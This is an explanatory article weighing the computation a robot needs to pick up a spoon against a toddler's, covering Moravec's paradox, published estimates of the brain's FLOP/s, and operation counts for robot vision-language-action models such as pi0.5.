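# The compute gap between robots and humans in perception and motor control

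## The claim, its terms and what picking up a spoon involves

The compute gap between robots and humans is the supposed difference between the computation a robot needs to see and handle things and the computation a human nervous system needs to do the same. Computation here means roughly the number of elementary arithmetic steps, or whatever corresponds to them in a brain. The usual example is a toddler who picks up a spoon without apparent effort, while a robot, people say, needs vastly more computation to do it and often does it worse.

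The idea comes from Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard have been easier for computers than the perception and movement of a small child. The roboticist Hans Moravec was writing about what is difficult for machines, whereas the spoon claim is about quantity. Whether it is true depends a good deal on which quantity is counted and what is included in picking up a spoon.

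### The steps of the act

The first job is to find the spoon. A camera delivers a grid of brightness and colour values, and nothing in the grid marks which values belong to the spoon, which to the fork lying across it and which to a reflection. The second job is to work out the spoon's pose, which takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The third is to choose a grasp, meaning a place to hold the spoon and a direction to approach it from. The review *Vision-based Robotic Grasping From Object Localization, Object Pose Estimation to Grasp Estimation* (2019) names these three tasks, but adds that many systems skip one or two and that some go from image to grasp in a single computation. The list describes the problem, and a robot or child need not solve it in that order.

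Estimating the pose alone can take several stages. In *Admittance-Based Motion Planning with Vision-Guided Initialization for Robotic Manipulators in Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a laboratory robot's software picks out distinctive points in the camera image and matches them to known points on the object. Some matches are wrong, so another routine removes those that are inconsistent with the rest. The software uses the remaining matches to calculate how the object's flat face is turned relative to the camera, defines three axes through the face and refines the result with a depth sensor. This method suits flat objects with plenty of visual detail. A polished spoon would probably be difficult because it is curved, nearly featureless and full of reflections.

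Then the arm moves. *Real-time Grasp Pose Estimation for Novel Objects in Densely Cluttered Environment* (2020) describes the basic sequence for a robot that empties a pile of objects. Its gripper always comes straight down, so three numbers describe the grasp, two for position and one for angle. The arm moves to a fixed height above the object, descends, closes the gripper, lifts, opens the gripper over a tote and returns to a position where the camera can see the pile. The robot looks again only after that, so a spoon that slid out during the lift would appear again in the next picture.

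*Phase-Based Grasp Classification for Prosthetic Hand Control Using sEMG*, a study on controlling artificial hands with muscle signals, examined frame-by-frame video of people grasping objects. The hand usually opened and formed the shape of the grasp while still moving towards the object. On average, it touched the object 1.02 seconds after setting off and held it firmly at 1.60 seconds, so more than a third of the act came after first contact.

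Much of what happens after contact concerns force. According to *Neural Correlates of Impaired Grasp Function in Children*, a person lifting an object between the fingertips first builds up grip force, the squeeze, and then lifting force, until the lifting force exceeds the object's weight. Friction sets how hard the squeeze must be. For two fingertips pinching a spoon from either side, the spoon stays put only while

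2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

where N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and metal, and m × g is the spoon's weight. A 50-gram spoon weighs about half a newton. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with about half a newton; if the spoon is soapy and μ falls to 0.1, each must press with about two and a half. Holding the handle by its end raises the requirement again, because the weight of the bowl twists the spoon between the fingers. A picture gives only weak hints about any of this.

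Picking up a spoon also requires correcting errors. *Control strategies in object manipulation tasks* (Flanagan, Bowman and Johansson, 2006) divides grasping, lifting and moving an object into phases separated by contact events, such as the fingers meeting the object or the object leaving the table. The nervous system predicts what each event will feel like and makes a correction when the sensation doesn't match. *Coding and use of tactile signals from the fingertips* (Johansson and Flanagan, 2009) adds that the brain selects a controller for each phase and tailors its commands to the object's physical properties.

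Robots can correct themselves too. The robot in *Kinematic Analysis and Integration of Vision Algorithms for a Mobile Manipulator* (2025) has a record of where its gripper should be relative to the object, for instance "three centimetres from the end of the handle", and reapplies it whenever its estimate of the object's pose changes. It updates that estimate during the approach until the object leaves the camera's view. A robot with only a camera must then rely on its last estimate, whereas a person would be starting to feel the object at about that point.

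### Moravec's observation and the two claims inside it

Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan disputes both that explanation and the paradox itself, which he says nobody has ever tested.

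People who cite that sentence tend to conflate the claim that perception and movement need a great deal of computation with the claim that they are hard to program. A task can have either property without the other. Multiplying two enormous tables of numbers takes a huge amount of arithmetic but only a few lines of code. A short, clever program that nobody has thought of yet would be very hard to write, but running it would take little computation.

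In 1976 researchers were already arguing over whether computing power or programming ideas were the main obstacle. That May, Moravec made the case for computing power in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). A later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), described the computers of the day as "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow" to match the nervous system at tasks it is specially wired for, such as seeing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had replied to the May paper within weeks. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) argued that existing computers, if well enough programmed, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision, but that even a billion times more power would guarantee nothing with the ideas then available. He accepted that the shortest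 path might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

McCarthy also had a good arithmetical objection. A slow computer can perform the same operations as a fast one, given more time. By Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's machine needed about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one image fully, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed were missing, somebody should have been able to show a program that could see, though very slowly.

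Moravec partly answered this in his essay when he wrote that more computing power would let researchers try out rival schemes and learn from the results. They can't do much of that when each image takes 44 hours. A shortage of computation can therefore make a program hard to write, which is probably one reason the two claims are easy to confuse.

Simple cases worked on the computers of the time. Creative Computing (1977) reported that a robot hand at Stanford University obeyed spoken directions, such as an order to pick up the small block on the left. Cluttered scenes were harder, and Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, recalled programs that took "an hour or so" at 10 MIPS to find objects in a jumbled bin. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, and Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, describes an instruction as a very basic task, like adding two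 ten-digit numbers or storing the result. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a machine a thousand times faster would run in under four seconds. For finding objects in a bin, at least, a usable program existed but lacked speed, which gives Moravec some support, though finding a spoon is only the first step in picking it up.

Moravec never held that computing power alone was enough. In *ripples and puddles* he calls the idea that the hardware is already sufficient and only concepts are missing plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing". A reply to comments on the 1998 paper, hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and apparently his own, says that unconscious skill takes "Teraops as well as Terabytes", meaning trillions of operations per second and an enormous store of knowledge. In *Rise of the Robots* he says he would be proved wrong if robots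 still lacked some human or animal skill once their computers had enough power to match the whole brain.

### Neurons, networks and operations

Comparing a brain with a computer requires a common unit, and the usual one comes from a similarity between nerve cells and a certain kind of program. A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses. A synapse is a junction between two neurons, where a pulse from one makes the other more or less likely to send its own. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker, and most theories of learning depend on this. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives figures of around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for the human brain, or about a thousand synapses per neuron.

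An artificial neural network is a program modelled on this layout. It consists of many small units, each of which takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. With inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the products are 1, −1 and 0.6. They add up to 0.6, which is not negative, so the unit outputs 0.6. Other units then take that number as an input. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which roughly correspond to synapses.

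The small sum above took three multiplications and two additions, each of which is one floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the format in which computers usually store numbers with fractions). A network that uses every parameter once to turn an input into an output therefore performs about two FLOP per parameter, or about 6 billion FLOP for a network of 3 billion parameters. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

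Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so any FLOP figure for a toddler depends on the rule used to convert brain activity into FLOP. Erdil treats one firing of a synapse as similar in complexity to one multiplication and one addition. He says the match is inexact, since firings are discrete events and the connections in an artificial network are not.

A network's parameters typically start out random, and training makes them useful. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, calculates for every parameter which small change would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this for each example and may go through the whole collection many times. For a robot, an example is often a demonstration, which is a recording of a person steering the robot through the task. Each example takes roughly three times as much arithmetic in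 training as in ordinary use, because the computer must also calculate the changes, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output.

Learning from examples is also the modern answer to the programming half of the problem. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that people do not consciously understand their own physical skills, so they cannot write them down for a machine, just as a violinist cannot teach the violin by instructions alone. But a machine can learn many such skills if the data exist. The company, which develops robot software, started with its existing vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trained the model further on everyday chores such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Most chores took under nine hours of new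 data, and the average success rate was 52%. A comparison model that had similar further training, but no earlier training on robot data, failed at every task. Nobody had to write down how to turn a key, but the model needed so little new data only because it had already trained on a great deal of robot data.

### Four things "more computation" can mean

A person who says that a robot needs more computation than a toddler may mean any of four quantities. Operations per act are the FLOP that the system performs while it picks up the spoon. Computation of this kind is called running compute. Energy per act is the number of joules this takes. Training compute is the total computation used to make the system able to do it. The amount of experience is the number of hours, attempts or demonstrations the system learned from. Experience is hardly computation in the strict sense, but people often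 include it in the argument.

A system can do better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose two hypothetical robots each pick up a spoon in four seconds. Robot A runs a large network on a new chip that performs 10 trillion FLOP/s and draws 50 watts. Robot B runs a network a tenth of the size on an old chip that performs 1 trillion FLOP/s and draws 100 watts. Robot A's makers had few recordings to train it on and went through them ten times. Robot B's makers had ten times as many and went through them once.

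| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per act | 40 trillion FLOP | 4 trillion FLOP |
| Energy per act (chip only) | 200 joules | 400 joules |
| Training compute | about 10^20 FLOP | about 10^19 FLOP |
| Experience | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |

(10^20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros.) Robot A needs ten times as many operations as robot B for each spoon, but half the energy. Its training took ten times as much compute, but a tenth of the experience. Which robot "needs more computation" depends on which row you mean.

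Training compute raises a further difficulty, because the amount assigned to each act depends on how many acts share it. If robot A picks up a million spoons in its life, its training works out at 100 trillion FLOP per spoon, two and a half times what it uses for the act itself. If its makers copy the finished network into a thousand such robots, the figure drops to a tenth of a trillion, which is negligible. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that each animal has to learn for itself, while what one robot learns can be copied to any number of others.

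It is also unclear when a toddler's training begins. Erdil argues against counting evolution as training, because the human genome has only around 3 billion base pairs, far too few to set the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's design and its way of learning, while the child must acquire the detail after birth. Even if training starts at birth, it is unclear whether a year of waving, mouthing and dropping things counts as practice with spoons. A robot could easily beat the toddler on one of the four rows of such a table and lose badly on another, so the claim needs a separate test for each row.

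## How much computation a human brain performs

Comparing operations per act requires a FLOP figure for the child's brain, and that figure depends on the rule used to convert brain activity into FLOP. Most published estimates for the whole adult brain fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range, and a few lie far outside it.

Many later writers rely on a single report, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He grouped the estimates into four methods, which start from what a part of the brain does, the brain's cells and synapses, its energy supply, or the communication between its neurons.

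### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand its job fairly well, and robot vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports on a small patch of the image and signals either an edge, meaning a difference in brightness between neighbouring points, or motion, meaning a change in brightness over time. The retina gets through about ten such images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

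1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The multiplication by 100,000 is shaky because it rests on a comparison of sizes. By Moravec's own count, the 100 billion neurons in the brain are 1,000 times the 100 million in the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given 10^12. Carlsmith's summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives possible factors from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's retina figure by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain.

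The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It can anticipate motion, signal when something expected doesn't appear, and adapt to different lighting. Carlsmith looked at neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells and estimated that a full-sized version would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He is very unsure of these numbers, partly because a network may use more computation than necessary to imitate the retina. Still, his estimate for the retina is at least 10,000 times Moravec's, and since the retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, there is little reason to expect closer agreement about the rest.

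Moravec checked his estimate against chess in *Power and Presence* (1998). Deep Blue, the computer that reached world-champion level in 1997, had specialised chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and later chess programs weaken the argument. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes another researcher, Paul Christiano, as saying that superhuman chess takes something much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes estimates that such a program can run on a network of fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. If that is right, Kasparov's brain was very inefficient at chess, and his results are weak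 evidence of its total capacity.

Carlsmith applied the same approach to the visual cortex, the region that receives and begins to process signals from the eyes. An image-classifying network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about a billion FLOP per picture. People can recognise around ten pictures a second, so keeping pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle guesses are that a network would need 100 times as much computation to classify pictures fully as well as a person, and that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity is used for anything like classification. The visual cortex holds between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain would be doing 10^12 FLOP/s of work, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With his lower and higher guesses for these inputs, which he calls "very made-up", the estimate ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

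### Counting synapses

The commonest method, and the one Carlsmith trusts most, counts the pulses that arrive at synapses. The sum is

synapses × pulses per second at each synapse × operations per pulse

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 pulse per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 pulses per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each pulse a synapse receives, which comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP covers the simplest models of how a pulse affects the next neuron, and the rest is a margin for complications. Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. He allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which adds another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s across 10^11 neurons. Learning, which changes the strength of synapses, also takes computation. He thinks it probably fits within the same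 range, partly because much of it happens slowly, but he counts it among the main uncertainties.

Carlsmith also collected older estimates, including those by Ralph Merkle (1989) and Ray Kurzweil (1999). They differ from the newer ones mostly in the firing rate they assume.

| Estimate | Synapses | Pulses per second | Operations per pulse | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
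| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, lowest | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, highest | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Erdil | 10^14 | 1 to 100 | about 1 | 10^14 to 10^16 |

Carlsmith thinks many of the earlier firing-rate estimates are too high. Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's upper values are also too high and prefers 0.1 pulses per second, because the fastest-firing neurons are small and should count for little in an average over synapses.

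All these authors assume that a pulse at a synapse is the right thing to count. As Carlsmith points out, if that assumption is wrong, they are all wrong, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some newer papers also add little independent evidence. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) chooses 10^16 from a literature range it gives as 10^15 to 10^17. It uses the number as a unit of measurement and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

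*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes 86 billion neurons, each firing 1,000 to 2,000 times per second and using 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing. But that firing rate is the physical maximum, set by the short pause a neuron needs after each firing. At Carlsmith's average of one firing per second or less, the total would be under 10^15 FLOP/s. A simulated neuron also needs some updating between firings, so the estimate should probably be reduced by less than that, but assuming that every neuron always fires at its maximum rate surely overstates the computation required.

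### Limits from energy and communication

The energy needed to erase information may set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, and ordinary FLOP erase bits. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 FLOP/s if it multiplied numbers the way present chips do.

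This ceiling is not a strict limit on what matching the brain would take, because the brain need not work by anything resembling FLOP, and in theory a long computation can erase very few bits. Several of the experts Carlsmith asked were nonetheless confident that the real requirement is far lower. Byrnes gives a reason to agree with them: a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length to carry a pulse, which is transport rather than computation.

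The brain's computation can also be estimated from the communication between its neurons. Engineers rate a computer's ability to move data by how many links of a large random network it can follow each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* estimates that the brain follows between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second, if each pulse at a synapse counts as one link. The few computers AI Impacts compared performed nearly 600 FLOP per link, so a brain with the same ratio would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have the same ratio, and there is no obvious reason why they should. Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 graphics chip and thought the chip was about equal or better, which would suggest that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

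### What would be enough and what the brain does

Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

He explains the difference with bridges. A builder wants to put a brick bridge across a river and has only an old steel bridge to learn from. By working out how many bricks could replace the steel, the builder can find a number that is certainly enough, though it may be far more than a clever design would need. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer unless one says more about what one wants to know. Likewise, a figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain means that a computer of that speed could probably do what the brain does, and perhaps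 a much slower one could too.

No one knows how much slower, but Byrnes gives an example from old video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer set out to write an exact emulator of it for ordinary PCs, and struggled to make the emulator run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that ignored the finer details of the console's circuits. A calculation that counts every synapse resembles the exact emulator. Byrnes would divide its result by perhaps 100 to correct for this, though he admits that he offers no justification for the number. He regards 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of one RTX 4090 gaming graphics card, as a very conservative upper bound for human-level intelligence.

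The distinction also matters when comparing a toddler with a robot. The robot's figure is a count of the operations its program actually executes, including wasteful ones, while the toddler's is a conversion of brain activity into equivalent operations. If the conversion credits the brain with too many operations, the robot will look as if it uses less computation relative to the toddler than it really does.

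### Complicated neurons and redundant ones

These figures may be too low, mainly because neurons are more complicated than the units of an artificial network. Most inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites, and a branch can combine several signals before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) built a deep neural network that imitates a single neuron. Carlsmith notes that if every neuron needed such a network, the total could reach 10^21 FLOP/s. The exact timing of pulses may also carry information, which would require finer and more frequent calculation.

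Neurons also release substances that drift through the surrounding tissue and alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells, and some neurons exchange current directly. The brain contains roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of these, the glia, may take part in processing information. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that including dendrites, and then the slower chemical and glial processes, adds orders of magnitude to the total. Carlsmith doubts this. He accepts that these processes may matter to what the brain does, but most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than ordinary pulses. The effect of a substance that takes seconds to spread does not need recalculating a thousand times a second, so it could be important and still require little computation.

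Estimates are much higher for copying a brain's inner workings than for only matching its performance. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain, which they say is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. Even at the same level of detail, the computation depends greatly on how the simulation updates synapses. Simulations typically update every synapse 10,000 times a second, which takes 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses at one operation per update. A program that updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives needs 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the same synapses, at Carlsmith's firing rates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this approach would reduce the computation for a whole brain by a few powers of ten, though the reduction is smaller in dense networks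 where many cells fire often.

Other considerations lower the estimate. Single neurons are noisy, and neighbouring neurons often carry much the same signal. If a hundred unreliable neurons together represent one quantity, such as the distance from the hand to the spoon, a computer can store it as a single number and skip nearly all of the work those neurons do. The brain also evolved under tight limits on space, energy and the speed of its cells, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. An engineer with faster parts might find a method that needs much less computation.

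Moravec's estimate already assumes savings like these. His 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones. That seems reasonable for an act like picking up a spoon, because a robot needs to reproduce only a child's movement, not the exact pulses in the child's neurons. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

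A computation with few operations can still need a large computer. In the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader objected that the brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to only a few of the others, while a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would turn 10^14 synapses into 10^15, and at 100 steps per second the card would have to perform 10^17 FLOP/s, nearly all of them useless. Memory speed would be an even tighter limit, because fetching 10^14 bytes a second would take about a hundred such cards. Byrnes replied that a program need not copy the wiring neuron by neuron. A program that did copy it, though, would need far more present-day hardware than the synapse arithmetic suggests.

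### How much of the brain a reach uses

Every figure so far is for the whole brain, but a child reaching for a spoon is also keeping her balance, listening to the radio and may be thinking about something else. The regions most obviously involved in reaching are the visual cortex; the motor cortex, which sends commands towards the spinal cord; and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement.

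Azevedo and colleagues (2009), cited by Carlsmith, counted about 86 billion neurons in the adult brain, with around 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18% of the cortex. If neurons were spread evenly across the cortex, the visual cortex would have about 3 billion, or 3% of the brain's neurons, which fits Carlsmith's 1% to 10%. Good counts for the motor cortex are harder to find, but it is probably no larger than the visual cortex.

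The estimate of the brain's computation depends mainly on the number of synapses, so counting neurons probably overstates the share used in reaching for an object. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but most of these are tiny cells with only a few inputs each. Byrnes estimates that the cerebellum has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. He also thinks the cerebellum largely compensates for slow nerve signals, in which case a computer with fast signals could omit much of it.

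The reach's share of the brain's computation depends as much on how active the areas involved are as on their size. Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 pulse per second is an average over the whole brain, and the neurons that drive a movement fire faster during it. If areas with a tenth of the brain's synapses handled the reach, and pulses arrived there at ten times the average rate, those areas would handle as many pulses as the whole brain does on average. The boundaries of these areas are also unclear. The visual cortex takes part in movement, prediction and learning as well as seeing, and Carlsmith reports that the idea of highly specialised cortical regions seems to have lost favour among neuroscientists. A reasonable estimate of the reach's share could be anything from a tenth of the brain's computation to all of it.

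The differences between a two-year-old's brain and an adult's matter more for skill than for this calculation. In much of the cortex, a two-year-old has extra synapses, many of which will disappear as the child grows. Moravec describes learning as a similar trimming, like carving a statue from marble. Many of the long nerve fibres also still lack some of their myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up pulses, so signals travel more slowly, but this does not change the number of signals. If a toddler had 50% more synapses than an adult, the estimate would rise by 50%, which is small compared with a ten-thousandfold uncertainty. The average firing rate of a toddler's neurons could matter more, but good figures are unlikely because measuring it would mean putting electrodes into a healthy child's brain.

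If the entire brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a one-second reach uses between a tenth and all of that computation, the reach takes 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP. This is probably the best guess available. The lower totals that Moravec and Byrnes favour would give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP. Carlsmith's plausible rates give a wider range, from 10^12 FLOP for a tenth of his lowest rate to 10^17 FLOP for all of his highest. If dendrites need to be simulated in full, even 10^17 FLOP would be too low.

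## How much computation a robot performs to pick up a spoon

A robot's operations are much easier to count than a child's, because anyone who has the robot's program can add them up. The total depends heavily on the kind of program. Several current models would use roughly 5 to 40 trillion FLOP for a five-second grasp. A robot that first queries a large language model could use a hundred times as much, and a program written only for grasping could use far less.

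### From camera image to motor command

*rMuscle* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, turns pictures into movements. Suppose a robot running π0.5 has three cameras and receives the instruction "pick up the spoon". A neural network called an image encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, each a list of numbers describing one small patch of the picture. The instruction becomes tokens too, roughly one per word.

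All these tokens then pass through a vision-language model, a network of about 2 billion parameters that was trained on pictures and text before it was trained on robot data. Each of the network's stacked layers has two steps. Attention updates every token with information from the others, so that the patch showing the end of the handle can be linked to the patches showing the bowl and to the word "spoon". A feed-forward step then transforms each token separately. The output is a large set of numbers that describes the scene in relation to the instruction, in a form the next network can use directly.

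That next network, the action expert, has about 0.3 billion parameters. It produces an action chunk, for instance 32 successive movement commands for the arm and gripper. The chunk begins as random numbers, and the action expert refines all of it in ten passes, using the description of the scene each time. Starting from random numbers helps when there are several good ways to hold a spoon, because the network can produce one of them instead of an average, which may be a bad grasp.

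Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *UniVEP*, treat this refinement as travel along a straight line from noise to movement. After a fraction t of the journey, each number in the chunk should be

(1 − t) × random starting value + t × finished value

Suppose the elbow's angle at one moment should be 30 degrees and its random starting value is −10. The network predicts the difference, 40 degrees, and the program adds a tenth of that to the angle on each of ten passes, giving −6, −2, 2 and so on. The program needs more than one pass only because the first prediction is rough. The network predicts again after every step, so the angle reaches 30 in slightly uneven steps.

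The finished chunk lists target positions for each joint. At 30 actions a second, its 15 actions last half a second. A separate controller compares each joint's measured position with its target and adjusts the motor, typically hundreds of times a second or more. This takes almost no computation. If each of 14 joints needed 20 operations a thousand times a second, the controller would use 1.4 million FLOP in five seconds, less than a millionth of what the networks use.

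After carrying out all or part of the chunk, the robot takes new pictures and starts again. Some robots begin the next computation while the arm is still moving, which avoids a pause. Either way, if the spoon slips just after the robot takes its pictures, the model cannot respond until it has processed the next ones.

### Counting the operations

The rule of two FLOP per parameter applies to every token that passes through a network. For one chunk from π0.5, counting only the image tokens and the 32 actions, it gives

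vision-language model: 768 tokens × 2 billion parameters × 2 = 3.1 trillion FLOP

action expert: 32 actions × 0.3 billion parameters × 2 × 10 passes = 0.2 trillion FLOP

or about 3.3 TFLOP in all, where a TFLOP is a trillion FLOP. The true figure is somewhat higher, because this leaves out the image encoder, the instruction and the comparisons between tokens that attention makes. About 94% of the counted operations go into interpreting the scene and only 6% into producing the movement, even though the action expert runs ten times.

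Liang and colleagues counted the computation of other models in more detail. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one arm, StarVLA used 1.908 TFLOP per chunk with four refinement passes, and FastWAM used 3.737 TFLOP with ten. StarVLA joins an action module to a vision-language model, much as π0.5 does. FastWAM is a world-action model, which learns to predict video or other features of the future scene along with the robot's movements. LiLa-WAM, a lighter model, used 0.466 TFLOP per chunk on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms.

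The rough estimate for π0.5 falls between the figures for StarVLA and FastWAM, so the rule seems to give the right order of magnitude. This is only a loose check because the models differ. The detailed count also relies on the same principle of two FLOP for each paired multiplication and addition, and it covers only the kinds of calculation that require the most compute. None of these numbers were measured on the chip.

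Liang and colleagues measured the time per chunk on LIBERO, averaging over hundreds of runs on an RTX 4090 graphics card. StarVLA took about 80 milliseconds and FastWAM took 338, which is about four times as long for twice the operations. Dividing operations by time gives about 24 TFLOP/s for StarVLA and 11 for FastWAM. Zhou and colleagues put the card's peak at 165 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, a common format for running these networks, so both models ran far below it.

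Part of the reason is that the chip must fetch each weight from memory before using it. In the vision-language model, each fetched weight is used for hundreds of tokens, but in the action expert it is used for only 32 actions, so the arithmetic finishes before the next weights arrive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that one feed-forward computation in π0.5's action expert requires 1.6 microseconds of arithmetic and 8 microseconds of fetching on an RTX 4090. Software also affects speed. They cut the time for a π0.5 chunk from 194 milliseconds to 46 just by replacing the standard software with a program tuned for this kind of work. A slow robot may therefore be performing fewer operations than a fast one.

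### A five-second grasp

If picking up the spoon takes five seconds and the robot computes a new chunk every half second, it computes ten chunks. Based on the per-chunk figures above, this would take 19 TFLOP with StarVLA, 37 TFLOP with FastWAM and just under 5 TFLOP with LiLa-WAM.

The number of chunks is an assumption, and a different robot could easily use more or fewer. If StarVLA started a new computation as soon as the last one finished, it would produce 62 chunks in five seconds and use 118 TFLOP. On RoboTwin, each of its chunks contains 50 actions and takes 2.411 TFLOP. At 30 actions a second, three of these chunks would cover five seconds and use about 7 TFLOP in total, but the robot would look at the spoon only three times.

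Failed attempts also add to the computation. Liang and colleagues trained StarVLA in four ways and had each version grasp a slender rod, fairly similar to a spoon handle, with a real two-armed robot. All four versions used the same number of refinement passes, but their success rates over 50 trials ranged from 38% to 84%. If each attempt took 19 TFLOP and the robot kept trying until it succeeded, with the same chance of success each time, the worst version would use an average of 50 TFLOP per successful grasp and the best 23. Better training can therefore reduce the number of operations needed to pick up a spoon without making the network smaller.

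### Planning slowly and acting quickly

Many robots divide the work between two layers. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) describes a large planning layer, which interprets the scene and decides what to do a few times a second, and a small action layer, which turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The action layer keeps following the latest plan while the planning layer prepares the next one. Other robots use a single model that goes straight from images to movement. π0.5 falls between these designs, since its two networks have different jobs but run one after the other for each chunk of actions.

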